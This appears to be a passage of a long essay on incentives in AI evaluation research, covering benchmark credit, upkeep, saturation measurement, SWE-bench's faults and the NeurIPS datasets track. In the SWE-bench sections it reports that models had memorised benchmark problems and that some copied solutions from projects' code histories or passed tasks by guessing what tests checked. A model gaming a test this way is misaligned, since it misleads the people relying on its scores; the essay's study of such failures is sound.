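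This complaint is compatible with the one that evaluation research gets too little credit. Reviewers use benchmark scores as evidence about a method, and an evaluation study tests whether that evidence is good. A hurried reviewer looking for a higher number will find one in a method paper but not in an audit, so the same habit can make reviewers trust scores too much and undervalue the work of checking them. Diaz-Rodriguez himself includes hypotheses about how to evaluate learning systems among the ideas that deserve more attention.

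The two complaints have different implications for new benchmarks. Diaz-Rodriguez wants fewer papers that compete for high scores. That would reduce demand for new leaderboards, but it could increase demand for well-designed measurements, because his experiments need a reliable way to detect the predicted pattern. The growth at ICLR also suggests that reviewers don't need to give datasets and benchmarks much extra help.

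Conferences could do more to support validation studies and audits. ACL Rolling Review could add a contribution type for evaluation methods, which would let organisers find suitable reviewers and count how many of these papers they accept. NeurIPS could tell reviewers that a rigorous study confirming that a widely used metric works is worth publishing.

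## Careers, unpaid upkeep and who pays for evaluation

After a researcher's study of a translation metric passes peer review, she still has to use it to get a job. A hiring committee will compare her with people who spent the same years developing methods, and it can count papers much faster than it can read them. It is hard to establish how much committees rely on paper counts, because most of the evidence is testimony.

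### Counting papers at the top conferences

The closest thing to a measurement is Luo's *ICLR Points* (2025), which sampled 57 doctoral students and postdocs. All had given a job talk at a top-30 computer science department in 2024–25, possibly the same one. Subfields publish at very different rates, so Luo weighted each paper by the number of professors per top-conference paper in its subfield. On this scale, a machine learning paper is worth 1 point, a computer vision paper 0.83 and an operating systems paper 4.31. The candidates averaged about 7.5 points from first-author papers, where being first author usually means having done most of the work. For someone who publishes only at the main machine learning conferences, that is seven or eight papers.

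Candidates in artificial intelligence averaged fewer points than those in computer systems, so their typical number is probably lower. Luo also had no data on applicants who weren't invited, so the figures can't show that papers got anyone an interview.

Building a careful dataset could reduce a doctoral student's first-author papers by roughly 20% in a six-year doctorate and 30% in a four-year one. Suppose a student normally produces 7.5 first-author papers in six years, or one every 9.6 months. If she spends two of those years on a dataset and gets one paper out of it, she finishes with six papers. In a four-year doctorate at the same rate, she would finish with 3.5 instead of five. A widely used dataset could easily make up for that, but she can't know in advance whether hers will be widely used.

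Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues describe the same problem from experience in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024). They say researchers who work on specific real-world problems may publish less because they often have to build a dataset first, sometimes with the permission of the community it describes. In their view, hiring committees often don't know how to judge these candidates, and many senior people in the area moved into it only after they had a job and a reputation. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a senior researcher could accept a lower chance of adoption than a student, but the paper gives no counts. One of its proposed remedies is for departments to employ data engineers, which would shorten the student's two years.

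Employers outside universities may be more flexible. One employer advertising on the NeurIPS website asks for a strong record at conferences such as ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS "and/or contributions to open-source AI research". Someone who has released a benchmark or maintains evaluation software could qualify under that wording, though one advertisement is weak evidence about employers in general. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which committees compare pairs of otherwise equal CVs, one with method papers and the other with datasets or audits.

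Departments also have to consider rankings such as CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their professors' papers at selective conferences. According to its *FAQ*, a paper must have at least six pages to count, its authors share one unit of credit equally, and citations aren't considered. A dataset paper at a listed conference therefore earns as much credit as a method paper with the same number of authors. But LREC, where language researchers publish many of their datasets, isn't listed. Releasing a dataset without a paper earns no credit, and neither does maintaining one for ten years.

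Sharing the credit equally also works against large teams. A professor gets 0.25 units for a method paper with four authors and 0.05 for a dataset paper with 20. CSRankings divides credit to stop people from raising a department's score by adding names to papers, and it leaves out citations because some universities have told staff to cite one another. These precautions are reasonable, but they also mean that a benchmark used in thousands of papers counts no more than a method paper that nobody uses.

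It's unclear how much this affects hiring. CSRankings says that it is mainly for prospective graduate students and that professors were already aiming for these conferences. At least one department follows the ranking, since Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* marks the conferences that CSRankings counts. The blog post *a few thoughts on csrankings org* (2017) warns that people plan their careers and publications around rankings because doing so is rational. The Computing Research Association had already recommended in 1999 that universities consider "artifacts" as well as journal papers in promotion decisions, according to *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021).

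### The low standing of data work

The best-known testimony about how the field regards work on data comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The team, at Google, interviewed 53 people who were applying machine learning to problems such as cancer diagnosis, landslides and poaching. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West African countries, mostly Nigeria. Startups employed 28 of them, 16 were at large companies and nine were academics.

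Interviewees said working on models was the way to gain prestige. Papers about models brought citations and made people competitive for jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and brought little reward. Clients and funders were also reluctant to pay for good data. Several people had never learned to collect it, because their courses used small, clean datasets that somebody else had prepared.

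The team mainly studied what it called data cascades, which are data problems that cause growing trouble later in a project. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one and 45.3% two or more. In one example, developers trained eye-disease models on clean images, and the models failed when specks of dust got onto the pictures. In another, a robotics group lost four months of medical data because information about how it was recorded was missing and collaborators had changed its format.

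These percentages only show how common data problems were, though they are sometimes read as a measure of how little the field values data work. Sambasivan and colleagues found cascades from conflicting rewards in 17 of the interviews (32.1%): eight of the 14 in Africa, seven of the 23 in India and two of the 16 in the United States. Most of those conflicts involved nurses, wildlife patrollers and other local workers whom the developers had asked to collect data on top of their normal jobs. One Indian health worker stopped collecting data carefully after noticing that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month either way. Paying more didn't always help, since high payments sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data.

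The interviewees were mostly building products, so their testimony may not apply to benchmark makers. Some were also recruited through personal contacts, and people who had struggled with bad data may have been more willing to talk. The benchmark developer quoted earlier, who saw no benefit to a PhD student in making a new benchmark, gives more relevant testimony but is only one person.

Omissions from dataset papers are better documented. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly et al., 2024) cites a survey of more than 100 papers that introduced computer vision datasets. Of these papers, 36.6% didn't describe the people who labelled the data at all, and only 7.8% reported their demographics. Of 100 papers on datasets with human subjects, five mentioned an ethics board or an equivalent. The survey's researchers concluded that dataset makers valued efficiency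 over care, and work on models over work on data.

The omitted details can affect results. Paullada and colleagues report that when Recht's team rebuilt ImageNet's test data, much of the difference from the original came from how many labellers had to agree before an image was accepted. Later researchers can't repeat such a choice if the paper doesn't mention it. Describing the labellers takes only a paragraph, so researchers more likely leave it out because they don't expect anyone to ask than because of the work involved.

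### Keeping a benchmark in order

A dataset paper adds a line to a researcher's CV, but correcting labels, answering users' questions, keeping the files online and scoring new leaderboard entries usually add nothing. Someone who spends one day a week on this upkeep for three years gives up about seven months of working time, or three quarters of a paper at the rate in the example above. Research grants add to the problem because they normally pay for a project and then end, while new users continue to need support.

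The German Credit dataset shows how long a mistake can last when correcting it is nobody's job. It describes customers of a German bank, and researchers use it to test whether programs can tell good credit risks from bad ones. Longjohn and colleagues, who help run the UCI archive that hosts it, explain that the documentation mixed up or wrongly described the categories of eight variables. Anyone who followed it would have mistaken tenants for homeowners. The statistician Ulrike Grömping tracked down papers on the data's origins, worked out the right categories and donated a corrected version in 2019, 25 years after the original. Researchers have nonetheless used the original widely.

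Most of those users probably had no reason to notice. A classifier gets the same accuracy whether the documentation calls a group of customers tenants or homeowners, so the mistake doesn't affect a comparison of methods, though it matters to someone who wants to know which customers a program treats unfairly. Even users who know about a correction may keep the old version to compare their scores with published ones, which is also why translation researchers keep using BLEU.

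Archives can do some of the upkeep that dataset makers neglect. Longjohn and colleagues want archives to number every version of a dataset, because several versions of the Iris flower data circulated for years with different measurements, which made some published scores impossible to compare. They also want each dataset to have a named person responsible for answering questions about it, though this wouldn't provide pay for the work.

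The archives also need funding. Papers with Code, a website that supplied much of the evidence on dataset use and metrics, belonged to Meta, which closed it in July 2025. Copies of its records survive, but the site no longer collects new results. A researcher repeating Koch's study of how unevenly the field uses datasets would now have to find another source.

Upkeep does get done when a large user needs it. SWE-bench, which a team led from Princeton released in 2023, asks programs to fix real bugs in Python software. OpenAI wanted a reliable measure of its own models, so it hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each one. They rejected about 68%, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could fail a correct solution. In August 2024 OpenAI released 500 of the better problems for free as SWE-bench Verified. If each check took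 20 minutes, which is a guess, the work took about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one person, and few students could pay for that much work.

### Authorship and prizes for contributors

Some benchmark makers who need help from many people have offered authorship in return. For BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models organised by Google researchers, anyone could propose a task on a public website, and people whose tasks passed review became co-authors of the paper. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the resulting paper, came out in 2022 with 204 tasks and about 450 authors from 132 institutions.

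The credit for such an authorship depends on how it is counted. CSRankings divides each paper equally among its authors, so one of 450 would get about 0.002 of a paper, but BIG-bench earned nothing there because it appeared in a journal. Google Scholar credits every author with all of the paper's citations, which run into the thousands. A hiring committee would presumably give an amount of credit between these two. Nobody seems to have asked the contributors whether authorship helped them. Any benefit came when their task was accepted, so the scheme gave them little reason to improve the task afterwards.

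Humanity's Last Exam also offered cash to people who wrote questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, wanted questions at the limit of expert knowledge. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, $500,000 in total, and authorship to anyone whose question they used. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the final set of 2,500 questions. The prize money averages $200 per question, though most questions earned their writers only authorship.

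The organisers tested each submission on leading language models and passed it to human reviewers only if the models failed. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 went to review. This screening can raise the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model also "fails" when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submissions had wrong answers and the models never matched one. Those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers would have had to catch nearly all of them, but the organisers didn't require them to verify a justification fully if that would take more than five minutes.

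In 2025 FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. In a review the organisers commissioned, experts disagreed with about 18% of a similar set. The organisers also invited the public to report errors and removed some questions. Errors may be less common in other subjects. Still, the prizes worked as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. The organisers paid for questions that stumped models, which is easy to observe, and got plenty of them, but they got less of the careful checking that would have been harder to reward. A prize for each error found before release would have suited their needs better.

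### Does money now solve the problem?

Companies and governments now employ people to do evaluation, and these jobs can pay well regardless of how many papers someone publishes. If enough of this money is available, it may not matter that universities reward the work badly.

AI developers pay for much of the evaluation of AI models. They employ teams to test their own models and commission tests from others. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. Companies also sell evaluations. LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes and began as a university project, raised $100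 million from investors in 2025.

Some of this money has paid for public methodology. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a software package for running evaluations, which saves other groups from writing their own. METR published its method for measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a person would take. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic explained how to do the statistics that benchmark makers often omit. For example, he pointed out that questions about the same passage of text aren't independent, and that accounting for this can triple the margin of error. He could write this paper as part of his job, whereas a student would have had to set aside a method paper to write it.

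These examples are evidence that some evaluation methodology gets produced without academic credit, but they don't show that there is enough of it. Employers choose which problems their staff work on, and they have most reason to choose problems that affect their own models. Of these examples, only SWE-bench Verified corrected an old and popular benchmark for everyone who still used it, and OpenAI was one of that benchmark's main users. Governments can fund work that isn't tied to a company's own models, and the United States has long done so for search engines through a programme called TREC. Nobody seems to have added up how much of the new spending goes to methods that others can use.

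### FrontierMath and its funder

Outsiders also need to be able to trust evaluations that a developer has paid for. The best-documented dispute concerns OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research nonprofit that made the benchmark, announced it in November 2024 but disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced o3's score. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned only then that OpenAI was paying for their work. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions.

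Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have insisted on being able to tell its contributors. Epoch had OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems, and it was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, to check for an unfair advantage.

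The set of 50 is a sensible but weak safeguard. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has seen. The standard error of the gap between that score and its score on the other 50 is about 6.7 percentage points, so Epoch could reliably distinguish an advantage from chance only if it were 13 points or more.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, compared with the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because the public o3 was a different model, OpenAI had probably given the earlier one more computing time, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But the retest did show the value of having someone other than the developer run the benchmark and publish the result. Epoch could do this even though OpenAI had funded the problems, so a conflict of interest need not make a benchmark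 useless if the benchmark's maker discloses it and keeps control of the testing.

### What the new rules ask for

Laws now add to the demand for evaluation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with standardised, up-to-date protocols. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have agreed that independent outsiders will evaluate such models unless, for example, the developer can't find anyone qualified. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks.

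These rules apply to particular models, so a developer can satisfy them by buying a test of its newest one. None of them requires the developer to publish the questions or the code. There are good reasons to keep these secret, since developers could train on published questions, and a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon might itself help someone make one.

An evaluation company has a stronger reason than a student to improve its methods, because it can reuse them for every client. If it audits ten models a year, a technique that saves two weeks per audit makes up for almost five months of development work in the first year. But publishing the technique would also help its competitors. We should therefore expect private evaluators to develop good methods and keep many of them to themselves, while government institutes and nonprofits, which have less to lose, publish more.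 The EU's demand for standardised protocols encourages private evaluators to share their methods, since a protocol can't become standard unless several organisations know how it works.

An evaluator can keep its test questions private and still publish how it chose them, how it calculated its margins of error and what evidence it has that the test measures the ability in question. Governments and developers could make this a condition of payment, at little extra cost to themselves. Outsiders could then criticise the test, and other evaluators could copy what works.

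## How long benchmarks last and how that changes the reward for making them

A company that funds careful evaluation work, or a student who gives up method papers to do it, benefits only while people use the result. Many benchmarks lose their value when they saturate, meaning that they can no longer reliably distinguish the best systems. If a benchmark saturates quickly, the people who checked it carefully have less time to benefit from that work, but someone gets the chance to make a replacement.

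### Benchmark histories up to 2022

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) traced the results on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language research. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. Many of the others could not saturate because hardly anyone tried to improve on the first scores.

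Ott and colleagues plotted the best score over time for 654 benchmarks that had at least five record-setting results over at least a year. Some benchmarks had several metrics, so this produced 1,079 curves, which they sorted by shape with a clustering program. The best score rose steadily in 460 curves (43%), rose early and then levelled off in 378 (35%), and stayed nearly flat before a late jump in 241 (22%).

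A curve can level off because nobody can score any higher, because methods have stopped improving or because researchers have lost interest. Ott and colleagues didn't know the highest achievable scores, so they scaled each curve between its first and best results. The shape of a curve therefore doesn't show why it leveled off, so the 35% isn't a count of saturated benchmarks.

Ott and colleagues found the same skew in dataset use as Koch's team. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% in language research appeared in as many papers as all the other language datasets, and the figure for computer vision was 21%. Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had launched with their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones.

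These figures come from Papers with Code, which missed many results. Ott and colleagues read 365 papers that cited 20 randomly chosen datasets, and estimated that the site had caught about a third of the papers with record-setting scores. The estimate is based on only 14 papers, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to three fifths. Missing results make a benchmark look less used than it was, so the 51% is probably too low. The records also end in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

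### How the saturation index works

More recently, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and, by the study's measure, found high or very high saturation in 29. Most of the 60 were unusually successful, because those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five such reports.

That measure is an index from 0 to 1 that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the noise in those scores. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth-best scores 0.90.

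1. The gap is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02.
2. The effective number of questions is n^α, where n is the actual number and α is an exponent that Akhtar and colleagues set at 0.5. Here it is √1,000, or about 32.
3. The standard error of the gap is √[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 32], or about 0.072.
4. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R = 0.28.
5. The index is e^(−R²) = 0.93.

Akhtar and colleagues class saturation as very high when the index is 0.9 or more, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01. The example therefore has very high saturation.

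The second step is unusual, since the ordinary formula would use all 1,000 questions. Akhtar and colleagues use a smaller number because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and they didn't want size to dominate the results. With the same scores but an exponent of 1, which counts every question, the standard error falls to 0.013, R rises to 1.56 and the index drops to 0.09, which indicates low saturation.

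The table makes the same change for five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as case studies.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with exponent 0.5 | Index with exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
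| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench is one of the 29 benchmarks in the headline figure, yet its gap is nearly three ordinary standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The default exponent therefore overstates saturation in some cases, but an exponent of 1 can understate it. If five equally good models each answered 1,000 questions and made unrelated mistakes, chance alone would produce a gap of about two points between the first and the fifth. The worked example has the same gap, and an exponent of 1 puts it in the "low" band.

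Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on this choice. When they changed the exponent from 0.5 to 1, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. A larger exponent can only lower the index, so the other 49 all moved down. A benchmark with 1,000 questions would need an original index of about 0.99 to stay in the high band, so the number with high saturation would almost certainly be far below 29. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the finding that nearly half are saturated is mostly a result of the chosen exponent and cut-offs.

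### What predicted saturation

In a statistical model with many predictors, benchmark age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the formula for the index. If the benchmark in the worked example had 10,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.93 to 0.78.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is weak. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend across age groups was not statistically significant. Benchmarks that developers had already abandoned were also less likely to be in the sample, which could hide an effect of age. If the default index is roughly right, the more striking finding is that so many benchmarks became highly saturated within two years.

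Several popular ways of protecting a benchmark from saturation showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after allowing for age. Benchmarks written by experts seemed less saturated than others of a similar age, though age differences between the groups make this uncertain.

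Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been in the high saturation bands, such a result would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The study was therefore unlikely to detect a benefit from privacy, and its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

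Because the study is a snapshot, it can't show whether benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster than they used to. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) asserts that a cycle that once took years now takes months. Among the quick cases, Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks on which models passed human scores within 18 months. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the general trend as unproven. Measuring the trend would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated scores for many benchmarks and estimates of their uncertainty.

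### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark may simply mean that the best models have mastered the task. On MATH-500, the top five models scored from 98.2% to 99.2%, which is between four and nine wrong answers out of 500. Some of the questions have leaked into training data, but models that get so few wrong probably can do this kind of mathematics.

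Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues found in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) that models become much less sensitive to small changes in a test as their performance on the task approaches saturation. This is some evidence that models with near-saturated scores have learned more than the quirks of one test, since a model that had learned only those quirks would be more likely to fail when the test changed.

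The index can't show whether models have mastered a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models are both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and stagnant when only the first is true. But they take the best score so far as the ceiling, so every benchmark automatically meets the second condition. LiveBench has the highest index of their case studies, even though its best models score only about 79% and so haven't mastered its tasks.

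A direct way to check for mastery is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether models score as well on them. The benchmark must also have measured the right ability, and many benchmark makers haven't shown that theirs did. Validating a benchmark is therefore still useful after the competition for the top score ends, because it helps readers judge what the models have mastered. By then, though, the maker has already received much of the credit.

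### What a short life does to the incentives

A short life needn't make benchmarks less attractive to build. In the earlier invented example, a researcher who gave up two method papers needed a 16% chance of adoption to break even. If benchmarks lasted half as long and earned half as much credit when adopted, she would need a 33% chance. But the field would also need new benchmarks twice as often, so her chance of adoption might roughly double too. The rewards would be smaller but available more often, which suits a cautious student better than a single large reward.

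Short lifespans are less favourable to careful checking. Suppose that checking the labels properly delays a benchmark by six months and makes each month of use 20% more valuable. Models keep improving during the delay, so the benchmark loses six months of useful life. If it would have lasted ten years, it loses 5% of its life and its total value rises by 14%, but if it would have lasted 18 months, it loses a third of its life and its total value falls by 20%. In this example, the check is worth the delay only if the benchmark would have lasted more than three years.

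For the benchmark that lasts 18 months, skipping the validation check is better for the whole field as well as for the maker, so some missing validation is not an undersupply. The incentive argument is therefore weaker for fast-moving tasks than for a dataset like German Credit, which people were still using after 25 years.

This argument has two limits. Checking can make a benchmark last longer, because wrong answers in the answer key lower the highest score that a good model can honestly reach. What people learn from checking one benchmark can also improve the next, so knowledge of how to write good tests may stay useful much longer than any single test. But that benefit goes mostly to the makers of later benchmarks, so the person who did the checking has little reason to take it into account.

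Makers can also try to extend a benchmark's life by making it harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% when a benchmark is new. It also quotes Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, as suggesting questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. This leaves room for progress, but a test on which every model scores near zero can't show which is better. Making a benchmark harder can also fill it with faulty questions, as probably happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

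### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench is a recent example of a popular benchmark that stopped being useful. After 18 months, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its checked set of 500 problems, and announced the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), most often tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that wasn't in the instructions. If all 82 problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so the apparent slowdown came partly from the test.

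OpenAI also found that some models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified. When it had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Scores on the benchmark therefore depended partly on how much of it a model had seen in training.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected. Someone in the discussion reported auditing the whole set, finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after raising the problem with the maintainers.

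In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks, with five engineers per task, and found 249 broken.

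By the lower count, about 23% of all the tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, and the other broken tasks had tests that were too lenient. A model that failed every task in that 23% could have scored at most 77%, so the best model must have passed some of them, by guessing what the tests checked for or by already knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark. The firm had found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past code changes.

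All three benchmarks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had described this fault in 2024, so the SWE-bench Pro team didn't need to discover it. They may have tried and failed to avoid it, since both later benchmarks took their tasks from real software projects, where people write tests to check one particular change. But someone could have found many of the broken tasks before release, as OpenAI's engineers did afterwards.

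Cost is becoming a less convincing explanation for why benchmark makers skip such audits. OpenAI says AI models can now find flaws that were once too expensive to look for at scale. The agents missed some problems that the engineers caught, but their findings would still have given the makers a useful warning. If makers still skip these checks as they get cheaper, weak incentives will be the more likely reason.

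### Many new benchmarks, few shared ones

If a short life encourages quick replacements, we would expect many similar benchmarks with few users each. The clearest recent example is research on models that analyse satellite images. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) found that 152 papers used 401 different benchmarks, most of them in only one or two papers. More than a third of the papers with results used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks used in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, though part of the rise may reflect more papers, and researchers have had little time to adopt the newest benchmarks.

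Even papers that used the same benchmark often reported different scores. In 252 cases, at least two papers tested the same model on the same benchmark with apparently the same procedure, and in 47 of them the scores differed by five points or more. On a cashew plantation dataset, the model CROMA scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. Corley and colleagues blame undisclosed differences in procedure and the lack of a shared program for running the tests. They argue that more datasets won't solve this, and ask for someone independent to build and maintain such a program.

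Their field may be unusual, and its problem isn't saturation, but benchmarks for language models show a similar pattern. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 416 benchmarks from the reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. It kept only 158 after dropping the rest, including those with scores for fewer than three models. By contrast, 56 of the models had scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the rarely used benchmarks may serve mainly as advertising.

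Conferences and developers also seem to value different benchmarks. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) looked at 321 benchmark papers that had won awards or prominent presentation slots at six leading conferences since 2023. Only 13 of the benchmarks (4%) also appeared in two well-known public indices or in the flagship model reports of at least two of five AI developers. Some of the rest were too new, and others were probably for specialised research that AI developers don't do. Still, researchers can earn a conference's highest honours for a benchmark that the large AI developers don't use.

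New benchmarks can also test much the same things. Barres and colleagues used a language model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks by whether they involved features of working in an organisation. Of the 66 that tested how models deal with scattered or conflicting information, 25 mainly tested whether models could reconcile contradictory documents, and only four required knowledge held by colleagues. Documents are much easier to supply than a realistic colleague, so the imbalance could be due to difficulty as much as haste.

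None of these studies measured how much work went into each benchmark. They show duplication and limited use, which we would expect whether makers were rushing or working carefully without coordinating. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing how much checking each benchmark got before release with how long it stayed useful.

### Repair, renaming and retirement

Makers repair old benchmarks, but they tend to release the result under a new name. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The audit estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions had errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions examined. The auditors released their corrected questions as MMLU-Redux. Six of the 60 benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample are versions of MMLU, including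 corrected, harder and translated ones. One would expect this renaming given the incentives, though it also makes clear which version a score refers to.

Other benchmarks get little visible upkeep. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, lists 137 as having stale code repositories and only seven as popular. A finished benchmark may not need new code, but many of the safety benchmarks that Chu's team tried to run needed repairs. The catalogue recorded fewer new safety benchmarks in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, so the number of new benchmarks doesn't grow every year in every area.

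Developers usually retire a benchmark without announcing it. Zhu and colleagues found that well-known saturated benchmarks appear less often in recent reports on leading models. Developers of other models can lose a useful comparison this way. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the benchmarks on which Indian models do best. A benchmark that can't separate the five best models may still separate weaker ones, or show how far behind they are. A missing score doesn't always mean that a benchmark has been retired, because a developer might also leave out a score to save money or hide a poor result.

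San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal process instead. The maker or an outside body would check a benchmark for saturation, leaked questions, label errors and other faults. It would then publish its reasons, say how to interpret past scores, suggest an alternative and notify users. If the faults were limited, it could withdraw only the bad questions.

They doubt that the people closest to a benchmark will start this process. An AI developer has little reason to retire a test on which its models look good, and a benchmark's maker may want to protect her reputation. OpenAI's two announcements are partial exceptions, but they came from a large user that needed a working test for its own decisions. Outsiders can take a simpler approach, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows. Epoch has kept the benchmark in its public collection and labelled it "Flawed".

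San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep official lists of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and require developers to update their reports when a benchmark they used is retired. Unlike a developer, a regulator has no scores of its own to protect. The office would need to hear appeals, because a mistaken listing could end the use of a good benchmark.

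## What the NeurIPS datasets track changed, 2021 to 2026

NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because the track's founders thought the conference gave researchers too little reason to make them. If they were right, rewarding this work better should have produced more of it, even though it had become no easier to do. By 2025 the track had received more than 5,700 submissions. It is harder to tell how much of that work the track caused, and whether the track produced validated metrics and audits as well as datasets.

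### The founders' diagnosis and design

In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) estimated that NeurIPS had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an unofficial record, lists 1,899 accepted papers for 2020, so these two kinds of papers made up less than 1% of the total.

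Vanschoren and Yeung mainly blamed incentives. Papers with top scores on well-known datasets were easier to publish than papers that tested on unfamiliar real-world data. They also thought NeurIPS had written its reviewing rules for algorithm papers, and they designed the track to correct this.

Under the new track's own criteria, reviewers had to check how authors had collected the data, whether it was biased and whether it would stay available, none of which matters much for a new algorithm. Review was single-blind (reviewers knew the authors' names) because authors can't always move a dataset to an anonymous website. Authors also had to submit a full account, in a format of their choice, of what the data contained, how people should use it and who would maintain it.

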